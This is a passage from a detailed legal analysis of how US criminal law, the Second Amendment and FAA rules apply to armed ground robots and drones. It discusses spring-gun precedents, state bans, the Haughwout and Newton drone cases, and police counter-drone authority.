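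A flamethrower is mostly outside this scheme. In 2024 Throwflame, an Ohio company, began selling the Thermonator, a remote-controlled, four-legged robot with a flamethrower on its back, for $9,420. It can throw fire about 30 feet. It does not fire a projectile with an explosive, so it is not a firearm. Federal regulators have not treated flamethrowers as destructive devices either. That definition includes incendiary weapons, but its examples are single-use devices such as bombs, grenades and rockets, and it exempts devices not designed as weapons. Sellers market flamethrowers for clearing brush and melting snow. The buyer therefore needs no federal registration or background check, though a shop would have to run a check before selling the same person a .22 rifle.

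State law adds a few limits. California requires a permit for a portable device that throws burning liquid ten feet or more, such as the Thermonator. In every state, arson, assault and reckless endangerment laws apply to a buyer who burns a neighbor's shed or chases someone with the robot. But selling it, owning it and walking it around a private field are generally lawful.

Ordinary state gun law applies more often to a ground robot with a pistol, though unevenly. Laws on carrying a gun are written for guns on someone's body or in a car, so a pistol on a robot that follows its owner down the sidewalk may not count as carried. Storage laws may fit better. Massachusetts requires owners to lock up a gun that is not under their control, and a loaded sentry robot in an empty house seems to violate that rule. An owner who was steering the robot at the time could argue that the gun was under his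 control.

### Guns that fire while the owner is away

American courts dealt with unattended weapons long before robots were sold. A spring gun is a firearm rigged to go off when an intruder trips a wire or opens a door. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty Iowa farmhouse had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door after years of break-ins. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure merely to protect property, and the court held that this limit also applies to force an owner uses through a device.

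*People v. Ceballos* (1974) applied criminal law to a similar trap. A California man whose tools had gone missing wired a pistol to his garage door, and it shot an unarmed sixteen-year-old in the face. The boy's companion was also unarmed. The owner argued that he could lawfully have fired had he been there, a defense that courts in some other states had accepted. The California Supreme Court rejected it for criminal cases because guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. The court also pointed out that children, firefighters or police officers might come through the door, and that a person on the spot may realize that shooting is unnecessary, while "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion."

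A robot-mounted gun that fires at anything warm is in effect a spring gun, and it is unlawful under these cases. Software that can tell a firefighter from a burglar would answer part of the court's objection, but it would not have helped Ceballos, because the boy who was shot was in fact breaking in. The court added that the shooting was unjustified even under the more lenient rule, because the burglary threatened nobody with death or serious injury. When the intruder is alone in the house, the gun usually has nobody to defend, so better recognition of intruders would not make the shooting lawful.

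The case is harder when a machine shoots an armed intruder on the stairs while a family sleeps upstairs. Under the reasoning in *Katko*, the owner could avoid damages by showing that he could lawfully have shot the intruder himself. In California, the *Ceballos* rule against relying on luck is an obstacle to using that defense against a criminal charge. The owner would have to argue that a machine able to assess the threat does not rely on luck, and would need good evidence of how reliably it assesses threats.

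Remote operation mostly removes the concern in *Ceballos* about the absence of human judgment, because an owner watching through the robot's camera can see that the intruder is a child, or is leaving, and can hold fire. The ordinary law of deadly force still applies, and it is less favorable to a distant owner than to one at home because the distant owner is in no danger himself. California presumes that a resident who shoots a violent intruder feared for his life, but only if the resident was inside the home, so an owner at his office cannot use the presumption. He could still fire to save someone else in the house.

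In Texas, the legality of using an armed robot to protect property can depend on whether the law treats its use as a person's act or as a trap. Texas lets people use deadly force to protect property in some circumstances, such as stopping a theft at night, but does not extend that permission to devices. A device may protect property only if its owner did not design it to cause death or serious injury, does not know that it creates a substantial risk of either, and acts reasonably in installing it. An owner steering an armed robot would argue that he fired the shot himself, while a prosecutor would argue that the robot was a device. Under the same rule, a robot that uses pepper spray on a burglar may be acceptable even when it acts alone.

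Some states punish people for setting a trap even if it hurts no one. Minnesota makes it a crime to set a spring gun or a similar dangerous device. Michigan forbids people to set a gun and leave it, except in the immediate presence of a competent person. A sentry robot with a rifle may well violate the Michigan law even while its owner watches through its camera from another city, because the owner, though perhaps competent, is hardly in the gun's immediate presence.

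Legislators took up remote firing in 2005, after a Texas website called Live-Shot offered to let customers aim and fire a rifle at animals on a ranch through their computers. More than thirty states have since banned the practice. California's statute makes it unlawful to shoot a bird or mammal with a gun "accessed via an Internet connection," so a hunter can violate it with an otherwise legal gun. The statute does not cover a hunter in a blind who fires a rifle on a tripod by radio, and whether that is legal depends on the state's other hunting rules. North Carolina makes it a misdemeanor to hunt or fish with a drone, although anglers may use one to find fish or drop bait.

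These bans rest largely on the idea that a hunter should be physically present at the hunt. They protect animals and do not cover a robot that guards a house, but they are an existing precedent for restricting the use of any weapon based only on where the person firing it is. The general bans now before legislatures would instead prohibit the machine itself.

### Harassment and bomb plots

A robot does not need a weapon to frighten someone. North Dakota's House Bill 1429, which became law in April 2025, amends the state's harassment and stalking statutes to address harassment and stalking with a robot, according to Open States' *HB 1429* (2025). No legislator in either chamber voted against it on final passage. Stalking laws generally punish a person's course of conduct, whatever tools the person uses. Even without the act, a prosecutor could probably have charged someone who sent a robot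 dog to a former partner's door every night. The act's main value is that it prevents defendants from arguing that the robot did the stalking and they did not.

Utah settled the same point for drones more generally. The Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of unmanned aircraft system* provides that a person may be guilty of any offense committed with the aid of a drone under that person's control. A pilot who deliberately rams someone can therefore be convicted of assault. If software was flying the drone, a defendant could argue that it was not "under the actor's control," but that argument would be weak if the defendant chose the target and launched the drone.

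Existing criminal law has been adequate for the most serious plots so far. In November 2024, federal agents arrested a man who they said was about to fly a drone with explosives into an electrical substation in Nashville, Tennessee. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a federal term that includes any destructive device, and with attempting to destroy an energy facility. The weapons charge carries up to life in prison, while violating the federal rule against arming drones carries a civil fine.

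According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, Representative Michael Day cited the arrest when the Massachusetts House debated its general ban. He also cited the prison sentence of an Arizona teenager who had planned to explode a bomb on a drone at a Phoenix pride parade. Both cases show that the danger is real, but neither depended on a law about armed machines, because police stepped in before an attack and prosecutors had heavier charges available. A ban would matter more for a person who builds such a machine without a plan that prosecutors can prove. Florida could charge that person for possessing an armed drone, even if it never flew.

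## Whether the Second Amendment protects an armed robot

A person charged in Florida with possessing an armed drone could argue that the drone is covered by the Second Amendment's "right of the people to keep and bear Arms." No court appears to have ruled on this argument for any drone or robot. The closest case, *Huerta v. Haughwout* (2016), involved the Connecticut teenager who armed his drones, but the judge decided only whether the FAA could demand documents and testimony about them. Any answer must therefore draw on rulings about handguns, stun guns and rifles. The Supreme Court is now considering two cases that could change that law.

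### The test courts apply

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's handgun ban and held that individuals have a right to keep weapons for self-defense, whether or not they serve in a militia. The right extends to "all instruments that constitute bearable arms," including kinds that did not exist in the eighteenth century. The Court called the contrary view "bordering on the frivolous" (quoted in Lerner and Lund 2009, *Heller and Nonlethal Weapons*). A robot is therefore not excluded just because it is new. But the Court limited the right to weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes and accepted that governments may ban weapons that are "dangerous and unusual."

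The Court returned to new weapons in *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016). Jaime Caetano carried a stun gun to protect herself from an abusive former boyfriend, and Massachusetts convicted her of possessing it. The California Law Review essay *Caetano* recounts that the state's highest court upheld the conviction after asking whether the weapon was dangerous and whether it was unusual. The state court considered stun guns unusual partly because they were "a thoroughly modern invention." The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside as inconsistent with *Heller*, but it did not decide whether the amendment protects stun guns. In 2018, in a different case, the state's highest court struck down Massachusetts's total ban on them.

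Courts now apply the test from *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). The Federalist Society's *Bruen's Preliminary Preservation of the Second Amendment* explains that the decision also extended the right from the home to carrying a gun in public. Under the test, a court asks whether the amendment's text covers what the person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its law fits the nation's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The Court rejected the approach of most federal appeals courts, which had weighed a gun law's benefits against its burden on owners. The government may rely on an old law that is similar but not identical to its own, and courts compare how and why each law restricts armed self-defense. The Court added that "dramatic technological changes" may call for a more nuanced approach, but said little about what that would involve.

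*United States v. Rahimi* (2024) gave governments somewhat more room to regulate guns. The Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold a law that disarms people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. It told judges to look for the principles behind old gun laws, since its precedents did not describe "a law trapped in amber."

None of these rulings defines exactly what counts as an arm, and appeals courts disagree. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, concluded that the term probably excludes weapons suited mainly to military use, and put the AR-15 rifle in that category. In July 2026 the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's bans on such rifles and on large ammunition magazines, according to Edwards (2026), *Third Circuit Says Ban on 'Assault Weapons' and 'Large Capacity' Magazines Is Unconstitutional*.

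On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court heard arguments in two cases about whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15s and similar rifles, the question set out in the Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026). ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) predicted a win for gun owners, while CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) and Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second Amendment* (2026) described a divided bench. The justices will probably rule by the summer of 2027. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Darrell Miller Discusses Supreme Court Review of Cook County Assault Weapons Ban*, Miller, a law professor there, observes that every opinion applying *Bruen* has consequences beyond the law at issue. This ruling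 is likely to as well, because the justices may have to explain how common a weapon must be to be protected and who has to prove it.

### The argument and its authors

The argument that the Second Amendment protects an armed robot has four premises: a robot with a weapon is an arm, a person who operates one keeps or bears it, the person does so for self-defense, and no historical tradition supports forbidding it.

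Much of this argument goes back to Terzian's *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013), which concluded that robotic weapons were "not yet arms" but that nothing in the law stops them from becoming arms. Szymanski's *Gunba Control* (2021) tested the idea on three imaginary machines, each with a built-in 9mm handgun that a person fires remotely: a drone that patrols a yard, a robot dog that guards the grounds or follows its owner as a bodyguard, and the "Gunba," which looks like a robot vacuum cleaner and works only inside the house. Szymanski expected courts to uphold bans on the drone and the dog but strike down a ban on the Gunba. Some of this analysis no longer holds because it depends on the weighing of interests that *Bruen* ended a year later.

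### Weapon or accessory

A government defending a ban could say that the pistol is the "arm" the amendment protects and the robot only moves it around, so owners would keep their guns and lose only a mount. Some courts have taken a similar approach to gun parts. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds, partly because it considered a large magazine an optional accessory. It accepted that the amendment covers parts a gun needs to work. The Fifth Circuit ruled in early 2025 that silencers are not arms, but later withdrew the opinion and assumed without deciding that the amendment protects them. The Third Circuit's decision against New Jersey's magazine ban favors owners.

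The owner has a good reply to the argument that the robot is only an accessory. Besides banning handguns, Washington required people to keep other guns at home disassembled or locked, and the Court struck down that rule too, even though it regulated how people kept their guns rather than which guns they had. A law that makes a lawful pistol illegal once someone bolts it to a robot also regulates how people keep guns, so calling the robot an accessory may not defeat the claim. That argument is weaker still for a machine with a built-in weapon that can fire only through the robot's own circuits.

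Szymanski identifies a harder problem, which is whether a court should treat the handgun or the whole machine as the arm. If the handgun is the arm, it is plainly in common use, but the robot is easier to dismiss as an accessory. If the whole machine is the arm, the accessory objection disappears, but almost nobody owns one. An owner would have trouble defining the arm as the handgun to show common use and as the whole machine to show that a robot is an arm at all.

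### Keeping, bearing and carrying

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote *Heller*, said in a 2012 television interview that the amendment "does not apply to arms that cannot be hand-carried," according to Truthdig's *The Right to Bear Rocket Launchers?*. The opinion interprets "bear" to mean "carry," and a person whose robot carries a gun is not carrying it. Terzian, whose article is largely an answer to this objection, argues that *Heller* did not create a hand-carry requirement and that the Constitution offers little basis for one. By Szymanski's account, Scalia's only authority for his 2012 remark was a dictionary definition.

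Scalia's reading also gives little weight to the word "keep." In *Heller* the Court understood keeping arms to mean having them, and a person can have a robot at home. The Court also quoted an eighteenth-century legal dictionary that counted as an arm anything a person "useth in wrath to cast at or strike another," which fits weapons that work at a distance.

The phrase "bearable arms" remains an obstacle because it seems to limit the right to weapons a person could carry. A robot the size of a vacuum cleaner would pass that test, but a 75-pound robot dog might not. Weight would be an odd basis for a court to use, since it has little to do with whether a robot is useful for defense or safe for bystanders, but it may be the easiest limit to find in the text.

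Some gun-rights writers are more interested in weapons to use against robots. AmmoLand's *Where's My EMP Rifle?* (2025) argues for a right to own a rifle that would disable an attacker's machine with an electromagnetic pulse. That claim avoids the difficulty over the word "bear," because a person would hold the rifle.

### Defense from a distance, and owners who cannot hold a gun

Szymanski's main example is Marion, a 76-year-old who lives alone. A man with a knife breaks in, and the police are at least eight minutes away. Marion locks the bedroom door, uses a phone to watch the intruder through the Gunba's camera, and fires. Szymanski suggests that such an owner might have arthritis and be unable to handle a gun safely.

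*Heller* offers some support for an owner who cannot use his hands. One reason the Court gave for Americans' preference for handguns was that they suit people who lack the upper-body strength to lift and aim a long gun. A robot that obeys spoken commands might be the only gun this owner could fire without help, so a ban on armed robots could leave him with none.

A government could respond that *Heller* protects the weapons Americans commonly choose, and that a rare weapon does not become common because one person needs it. It could also point to alternatives, such as a gun on a wheelchair mount that the owner fires with a switch. That would not be a robot under the Massachusetts bill's definition, because it does not work at a distance from its operator. But a wheelchair mount is little use to someone who is in bed when a burglar arrives. A disabled owner would probably do best to ask for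 an individual exemption from the ban. The court could then decide on evidence about one person and one machine, without ruling on armed robots generally.

The self-defense premise is weaker when nobody is in danger. *An Unstable Core*, also in the California Law Review, proposes that courts use the requirements of self-defense law, such as necessity and proportionality, to decide when the amendment protects carrying a loaded gun. It acknowledges that these requirements are less suited to acts long before a confrontation, such as acquiring a weapon. Applied to robots, this approach would let a state punish an owner who uses one to shoot a burglar in an empty house, but it would do much less to justify a ban on buying the robot.

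Szymanski sees distance as an advantage because a parent on a night shift could protect children asleep at home. He also cites a study of more than 130 police shootings in Dallas, in which officers hit their targets 35 percent of the time. He suggests that targeting software could do better than a frightened person. The study is evidence that people shoot badly under stress, but it doesn't show how well a robot would shoot in a dark hallway. Szymanski concedes that video may not prevent mistaken identity. Between 2015 and 2018, at least 47 Americans shot friends, relatives, roommates or emergency responders whom they took for intruders.

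Terzian also makes an argument that does not depend on a robot being an arm. In *Ezell v. City of Chicago* (2011), the Seventh Circuit ruled against a city ban on firing ranges, reasoning that a right to have guns implies a right to practice with them. Terzian argues that the amendment likewise implies a right to employ a bodyguard, whether human or robot. Szymanski expects governments to reply that human bodyguards have licenses and use their own judgment, while a robot dog does only what its operator orders. A robot that chose its own targets would partly answer that objection, but it would be much more like a spring gun.

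### Common use

Armed robots are still rare, which helps governments defend restrictions on them. In *Caetano*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought stun guns were common enough to protect and cited an estimate of about 200,000 civilian owners. Far fewer civilians own armed robots. A few novelties, such as the flamethrower-carrying Thermonator, are on sale, but there is no real market in robots for home defense.

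The best answer to this is that the test is circular. A state that bans a new weapon early enough ensures that it never becomes common, and can then defend the ban by pointing out that few people own one. As an appeals judge, Brett Kavanaugh acknowledged this problem in a 2011 dissent but thought courts could manage it. The Seventh Circuit called such circular reasoning absurd in 2015, even as it upheld a local ban on assault weapons. Szymanski accepts that an early ban might succeed and concludes that manufacturers would be better off selling their robots before legislators act. If so, the bans now before state legislatures could affect the constitutional question by keeping armed robots rare.

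*Supreme Court asks* (Bragg 2026) frames the AR-15 cases as a dispute over whether a weapon can be too popular to ban. Few people own armed robots, so a ruling that rests on the millions of AR-15s in private hands would do little for robot owners. A ruling that any bearable weapon is presumptively an arm would help them more.

The burden of proving common use also matters. Some courts treat common use as part of the textual question, so the owner must show that people commonly have the weapon. Others treat it as part of the historical question, so the government must show that the weapon is dangerous and unusual. In *Calce v. City of New York* (2025), a federal trial judge upheld New York's restrictions on stun guns because the challengers had not proved that stun guns were in common use for self-defense. The owner of an armed robot would have much less evidence of common use.

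Even if the government bears the burden, the Second Amendment may not protect a lethal robot. Alito wrote that a government may ban a weapon only if it is both dangerous and unusual, and a robot with a pistol is arguably both. A robot with a stun gun is clearly unusual but not clearly dangerous.

### Spring guns and other historical comparisons

Old laws against spring guns are the closest comparison governments have for a ban on robots that fire without a person's command. In 1771 New Jersey fined anyone who set a gun to go off by a string, rope "or other Contrivance," and several states passed similar laws in the nineteenth century. These laws let people own guns and forbade only leaving one rigged to fire by itself. Legislatures passed them mainly because such a gun will shoot whoever sets it off, though New Jersey's act was also meant to preserve deer. A ban on such robots restricts owners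 in much the same way and for much the same reason.

Better software somewhat weakens the comparison between armed robots and traps. Weaver (2022), in *AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, expects military technology to reach consumers in forms such as home security systems that identify a threat before using force. The government could still reply that the old laws made no exception for well-designed traps.

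The comparison to spring guns fits a remotely operated robot poorly, because a person sees the target and decides to shoot. To rely on the spring-gun laws, a government would have to find a broader principle in them, such as a power to forbid any weapon whose user is somewhere else. *Rahimi* lets courts reason from principles, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, cautioned against stating them so generally that they dilute the right. Modern laws do not solve this problem, because the state bans on hunting over the internet began in 2005 and the federal rule against armed drones dates from 2018. Szymanski thought a court might treat the federal rule as a historical regulation and presume it valid. That argument was doubtful in 2021 and is weaker now that *Bruen* directs courts to much older laws.

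Governments can draw on another historical tradition to restrict armed robots outdoors. Szymanski predicted that a ban on the robot dog would survive because people on the street could not tell whether it was walking with its owner or about to shoot them. A court can no longer uphold a ban just by weighing that fear against the owner's interest. But early American law punished people who went armed with dangerous or unusual weapons to terrify the public, and the Court relied on those laws in *Rahimi*. A robot that walks down a sidewalk with a pistol on its back comes fairly close to what they prohibited. The comparison is weaker for a robot in a fenced yard and does not work for one in a bedroom.

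### Which limits are likely to survive

Bans on robots that carry explosives look safest from a Second Amendment challenge. In *United States v. Tagg* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit held that the amendment does not protect pipe bombs, because law-abiding people do not typically keep them for lawful purposes. Attaching a pipe bomb to a drone would not strengthen the owner's claim. Bans on lethal robots that fire without a human decision are nearly as safe. The spring-gun laws support them, and some of these robots would be machine guns, which federal appeals courts have repeatedly allowed Congress to ban.

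A ban on flying armed drones outdoors would probably also survive a Second Amendment challenge. Few people own such drones, and Szymanski notes that one can crash and leave a loaded gun for anyone to pick up.

A remotely operated pistol robot that stays indoors is a closer case. Szymanski thought a ban on the Gunba would "almost certainly" fail if the owner had to enter a passcode before firing, the manufacturer registered and monitored the robot, and the robot shut down when anyone took it out of the house. But he assumed a court would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding form of the weighing that *Bruen* rejected. Today the result would depend largely on whether the court examined the pistol or the whole machine, and if it chose the machine, the government would probably win. State constitutions are unlikely to help because, although more than forty protect an individual right to arms,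 Szymanski reports that most state courts uphold any restriction they find reasonable.

A total ban on keeping a stun-gun robot at home is the restriction most open to challenge, because the weapon is designed not to kill and *Heller* treats the home as the place where the right is strongest. The general bans proposed in several states cover less-lethal weapons, so they could be challenged on this ground. Massachusetts would be a likely place for such a case, since its highest court has held that the state may regulate stun guns but may not ban them outright. A judge upholding a ban there would have to explain why a resident loses that protection when the stun gun is on a robot he controls. The state's best argument is that the resident can still buy an ordinary stun gun, but that argument is weak if he is physically unable to hold one.

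## Armed drones under federal aviation law

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids any person to operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorization from the FAA Administrator. The ban applies to police departments as well as to hobbyists and companies, because federal aviation law counts a governmental authority as a person.

### What section 363 forbids

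Congress took the definition of a dangerous weapon from the criminal statute that keeps weapons out of federal buildings. The definition depends on how people use a thing and what it can do, and the only exception is a pocketknife with a blade shorter than two and a half inches. The FAA gives guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples.

It is less clear whether the ban covers less-lethal weapons. A stun gun rarely kills, so its maker could argue that it is not "readily capable" of causing death or serious injury. But a person shocked at the top of a staircase can fall and die. Federal prosecutors also treated stun guns and chemical spray as dangerous weapons when they charged some January 6 rioters with assaulting police, though under a different statute. A cautious police department would ask the FAA before flying a drone armed with a stun gun or chemical spray.

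Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum civil fine for each violation of the weapons ban from $25,000 to a little over $30,000. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 did not change the ban but raised the maximum fine for unsafe or unauthorized drone flights in general to $75,000. The FAA might therefore collect more by treating an armed flight as a reckless one.

The FAA does not seem to have announced any fine under section 363. Its 2019 public warning did not name anyone it had penalized. In serious cases, federal prosecutors have used criminal laws instead. In 2020 a judge sentenced a Pennsylvania man to five years in prison after prosecutors accused him of dropping explosives from a drone near a former girlfriend's home. His crimes included possessing homemade bombs and flying an unregistered drone.

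Other FAA rules would forbid many armed flights even without section 363. People who fly small drones for work may not carry hazardous material, which includes ammunition, explosives and gasoline, so they may not fly a drone carrying a loaded pistol even if no one fires it. Pilots also may not fly in a careless or reckless way that endangers someone else's life or property, or drop an object in a way that creates an undue hazard.

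The hazardous-material rule does not cover people who fly purely for fun under the separate recreational rules. That gap was larger before 2018, because a 2012 law barred the FAA from writing any rule about model aircraft. Section 363 has no exception for recreation.

In July 2026 the Nebraska company Drone Amplified announced that the FAA had cleared its drone for avalanche control, according to DRONELIFE.

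### The Haughwout case

The drones that helped prompt these laws came before a federal judge in 2016. *Huerta v. Haughwout et al* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, describes two YouTube videos that the FAA traced to Austin Haughwout, a young man in the town of Clinton. In the first, from July 2015, a drone about 18 inches long hovers several feet above the ground in the woods and fires a handgun. In the second, from that December, a larger drone scorches a turkey on a spit with a flamethrower. The flames sometimes reach twenty feet, but the drone never rises more than about eight feet.

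The FAA subpoenaed Haughwout and his father, Bret, for testimony under oath, records about the flamethrower, details of any advertising income from the videos and the names of everyone present. The two refused, arguing that the FAA had no authority over the devices. Congress defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air." The Haughwouts argued that this definition could cover baseballs and pizza dough, and that the agency had to explain its limits before it could investigate anyone.

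Judge Jeffrey Meyer ordered the Haughwouts to comply with the FAA's subpoenas. To enforce a subpoena, an agency needs only a legitimate purpose, a request for relevant information it does not already have, and proper procedure. The FAA had a rule against careless or reckless flying, which a drone firing a handgun might have broken. Meyer thought the devices could plausibly be aircraft, but he did not decide that they were, or that the Haughwouts had broken any rule. He left them free to invoke their right against self-incrimination.

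Meyer also doubted that the FAA's authority extended all the way to the ground on private land. The agency, he wrote, seemed to believe it had "regulatory sovereignty over every cubic inch of outdoor air." But the aviation statute refers to "navigable airspace," and the Supreme Court had recognized in 1946 that a landowner owns the low air he can use. Meyer questioned whether Congress meant to regulate flights over a person's own land that pose no plausible threat to air transport, and whether the Constitution would allow it. He did not have to decide either question, so his remarks bind no other court. Tidgren, a commentator at Iowa State University, likewise calls the case "the wrong procedural posture to create new law" in *Federal Judge Suggests Limits to FAA Authority to Regulate Airspace*.

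Section 363, which Congress passed two years later, removes much of the doubt for armed drones. Its ban covers operating an armed drone and does not mention navigable airspace. It is still unsettled whether the Constitution lets Congress forbid a flight eight feet above the pilot's own grass. Meyer cited *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it had too little to do with interstate commerce. The government could answer that drones and guns are sold across state lines, and that courts often let Congress regulate local conduct as part of a wider scheme. The government would probably win, but no court seems to have ruled on this question.

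### Police flights and permission to carry a weapon

A police department can fly drones under the same rules as a business, or as a government operator with a certificate from the FAA. Police1 (2025) reports that the FAA renamed this approval a Certificate of Waiver in April 2025 and moved all applications to a single office. According to Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations*, an applicant must be a government body of a kind that the aviation statute recognizes, such as a political subdivision of a state, and must fit Congress's definition of a public safety organization. The waiver relaxes the usual rules on right of way and minimum altitude.

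The FAA now approves unarmed police flights fairly readily. According to DroneXL (2026), the drone maker Skydio announced in March 2026 that 12 agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, had permission for one pilot to fly up to four drones at once. But a waiver of the altitude rules does not lift the ban on weapons, which require separate authorization.

The FAA appears never to have authorized a police department to fly a weapon. The country's largest police union, the Fraternal Order of Police (2026), asked the agency in February 2026 to start. The union complained that earlier administrations' inaction had kept drones with "de-escalatory capabilities" from officers. It proposed a pilot or study program in which trained police would use American-made devices that incapacitate people without killing them. The request suggests the union thinks section 363 covers such devices,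 since police would not otherwise need the FAA's permission.

The Administrator could grant the request without a new law, and section 363 sets no standard for the decision. It does not require public comment or a finding that the weapon is safe or that police need it.

Some members of Congress want the FAA to consider police use of "non-lethal de-escalation" drones. Nehls, a Texas representative, offered an amendment to the bill that became the 2024 reauthorization act, which would have given the FAA a year to begin studying that use. The U.S. Congress' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill, and *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill, would each create a pilot program while expressly reaffirming section 363. The Office of Senator Jim Justice, who introduced the Senate bill, gives active shooters and hostage situations as examples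 of when police might use the drones. Neither bill had left committee by June 2026, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Where the FAA's power stops

Section 363 applies only to aircraft, so a police department that could not get FAA permission to fly a drone armed with a stun gun could mount the same stun gun on a ground robot without any federal agency's approval.

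The FAA's position on indoor flight may extend beyond commercial operators. Meyer quoted a page on the FAA's website, addressed to drone owners in general, where the agency wrote that it "does not regulate indoor UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] use." If that view holds for armed drones, companies that want to keep them inside schools may not need the agency's permission. Police at a standoff usually would, because a drone launched from the street has to fly outdoors to reach the house.

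The FAA also has little role in judging when force is justified. Congress gave it the job of keeping flights safe, including for people on the ground. An officer could follow every altitude rule and still use a drone to shoot a fleeing shoplifter. The FAA could attach conditions to an authorization, perhaps limiting it to hostage rescues, but its staff are experts in aviation, not policing. If the agency approved armed police drones on aviation grounds alone, state law, department policy and the Fourth Amendment would be the only limits on when officers fired.

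Deliberately flying an unarmed drone into a person probably does not violate section 363, because the drone is not "equipped or armed with" a weapon. The rule against reckless flying fits better, since the pilot has endangered another person's life.

### State and city rules after Newton

The leading case on federal limits to local drone rules is *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017). Michael Singer, a resident of Newton, Massachusetts, who held an FAA drone certificate, challenged four provisions of the city's drone ordinance, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down all four. Two required permission to fly and together amounted to a ban. The others required owners to register their drones with the city and prohibited flying beyond the operator's sight.

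Singer's broadest argument was that federal law leaves no room for local drone rules. Judge William Young rejected it because the FAA had written that state and local governments might best handle some matters, such as privacy. He then considered whether each provision conflicted with federal law. The registration rule did, because the FAA had declared federal registration exclusive. The line-of-sight rule did too, because the FAA has its own line-of-sight rule and a process for waiving it.

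Newton lost even though it acted mainly to protect residents' privacy, which the FAA accepts as a local concern. A good local purpose is therefore not enough if the rule controls where drones fly or how people pilot them. The rest of the ordinance, including its ban on using drones for surveillance, stayed in force because Singer had not challenged it. Newton appealed but later dropped the appeal, according to Rupprecht Law, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other courts may follow the decision but do not have to.

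A ban on arming drones differs from the rules Newton lost in court. It closes no airspace, since a pilot can remove the gun and fly the same route. The FAA's 2015 fact sheet on state and local drone laws also listed a ban on attaching firearms to drones as an example of a law that federal regulation generally leaves to the states. Young relied on the same fact sheet when he struck down Newton's registration rule.

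Someone with FAA authorization for an armed drone would have the best case against a state ban. The operator could comply with both federal and state law by flying unarmed, so the argument would have to be that the ban obstructs a federal objective. That argument looks weak under current law, because Section 363 is a prohibition, and an authorization lifts it for one operator without guaranteeing state permission. The argument would be stronger if Congress created a national pilot program for armed police drones. Even then, a state could probably bar its own police from taking part.

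Federal law could still preempt a badly drafted weapon ban. If a city barred armed drones only below 400 feet, or required them to carry particular navigation equipment, it would be regulating flight much as Newton did.

### Disabling other people's drones

Until December 2025, local police who shot down or jammed a threatening drone risked committing a federal crime. Federal law forbids destroying aircraft, including drones. Taking over a drone's radio link can also violate wiretapping and computer intrusion laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Only a few federal agencies had permission to stop drones in these ways.

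The Safer Skies Act extended that permission to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison officers. The president signed it on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense authorization law. Adams sums up the change in *Breaking the Law Within the Law* by saying that officers may now "break the law within the confines of the law."

The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on July 1, 2026, which took effect immediately. Officers who only detect or track drones, or warn their pilots, must take an online course and pass a test. Officers who jam, seize or destroy drones must finish a two-week residential course at an FBI center in Huntsville, Alabama. A supervisor must sign a plan for the operation, and officers may use only equipment on a federal list. Before acting against a drone, officers must decide from all the circumstances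 that it poses a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate. They must tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system that disables drones, and their agency must report any action against a drone within 48 hours.

Few officers can use the new power yet. The FBI center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1. Its classes hold at most 16 students, according to the Police Executive Research Forum (2026). If the center ran one class at a time all year, it would train about 400 officers. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies.

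In October, 29 governors asked for more counter-drone training capacity (Walsh 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti called the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck (2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). The rule already lets the attorney general approve other sites.

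The two departments took public comments on the interim rule but had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reconsider its supporting decisions, arguing that they depart from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Local agencies' authority ends on December 31, 2031, unless Congress extends it (FCC 2026).

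### Force against a machine and force against a person

The Safer Skies Act lets police use force against a drone but does not authorize force against its pilot. The Secret Service used an electronic jammer to bring down a drone during an Army-Navy football game in Baltimore that President Trump attended, according to *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore* (2026). The pilot can lose the drone in such an operation, and the falling drone could hurt someone below. If officers use force to arrest the pilot, the ordinary law on police force applies.

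Federal law sets more detailed conditions for police action against drones than for police use of armed robots against people. A local officer may jam a hobbyist's quadcopter only after two weeks of federal training, with approved equipment and a signed plan, and the officer's agency must report to the federal government afterward. No federal statute imposes these requirements when the same officer uses a ground robot to fire a shotgun at a person. Congress had a practical reason for this caution, because a jammer can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones. Still, the interim rule shows that the federal government can write specific conditions for force that police use through a machine.

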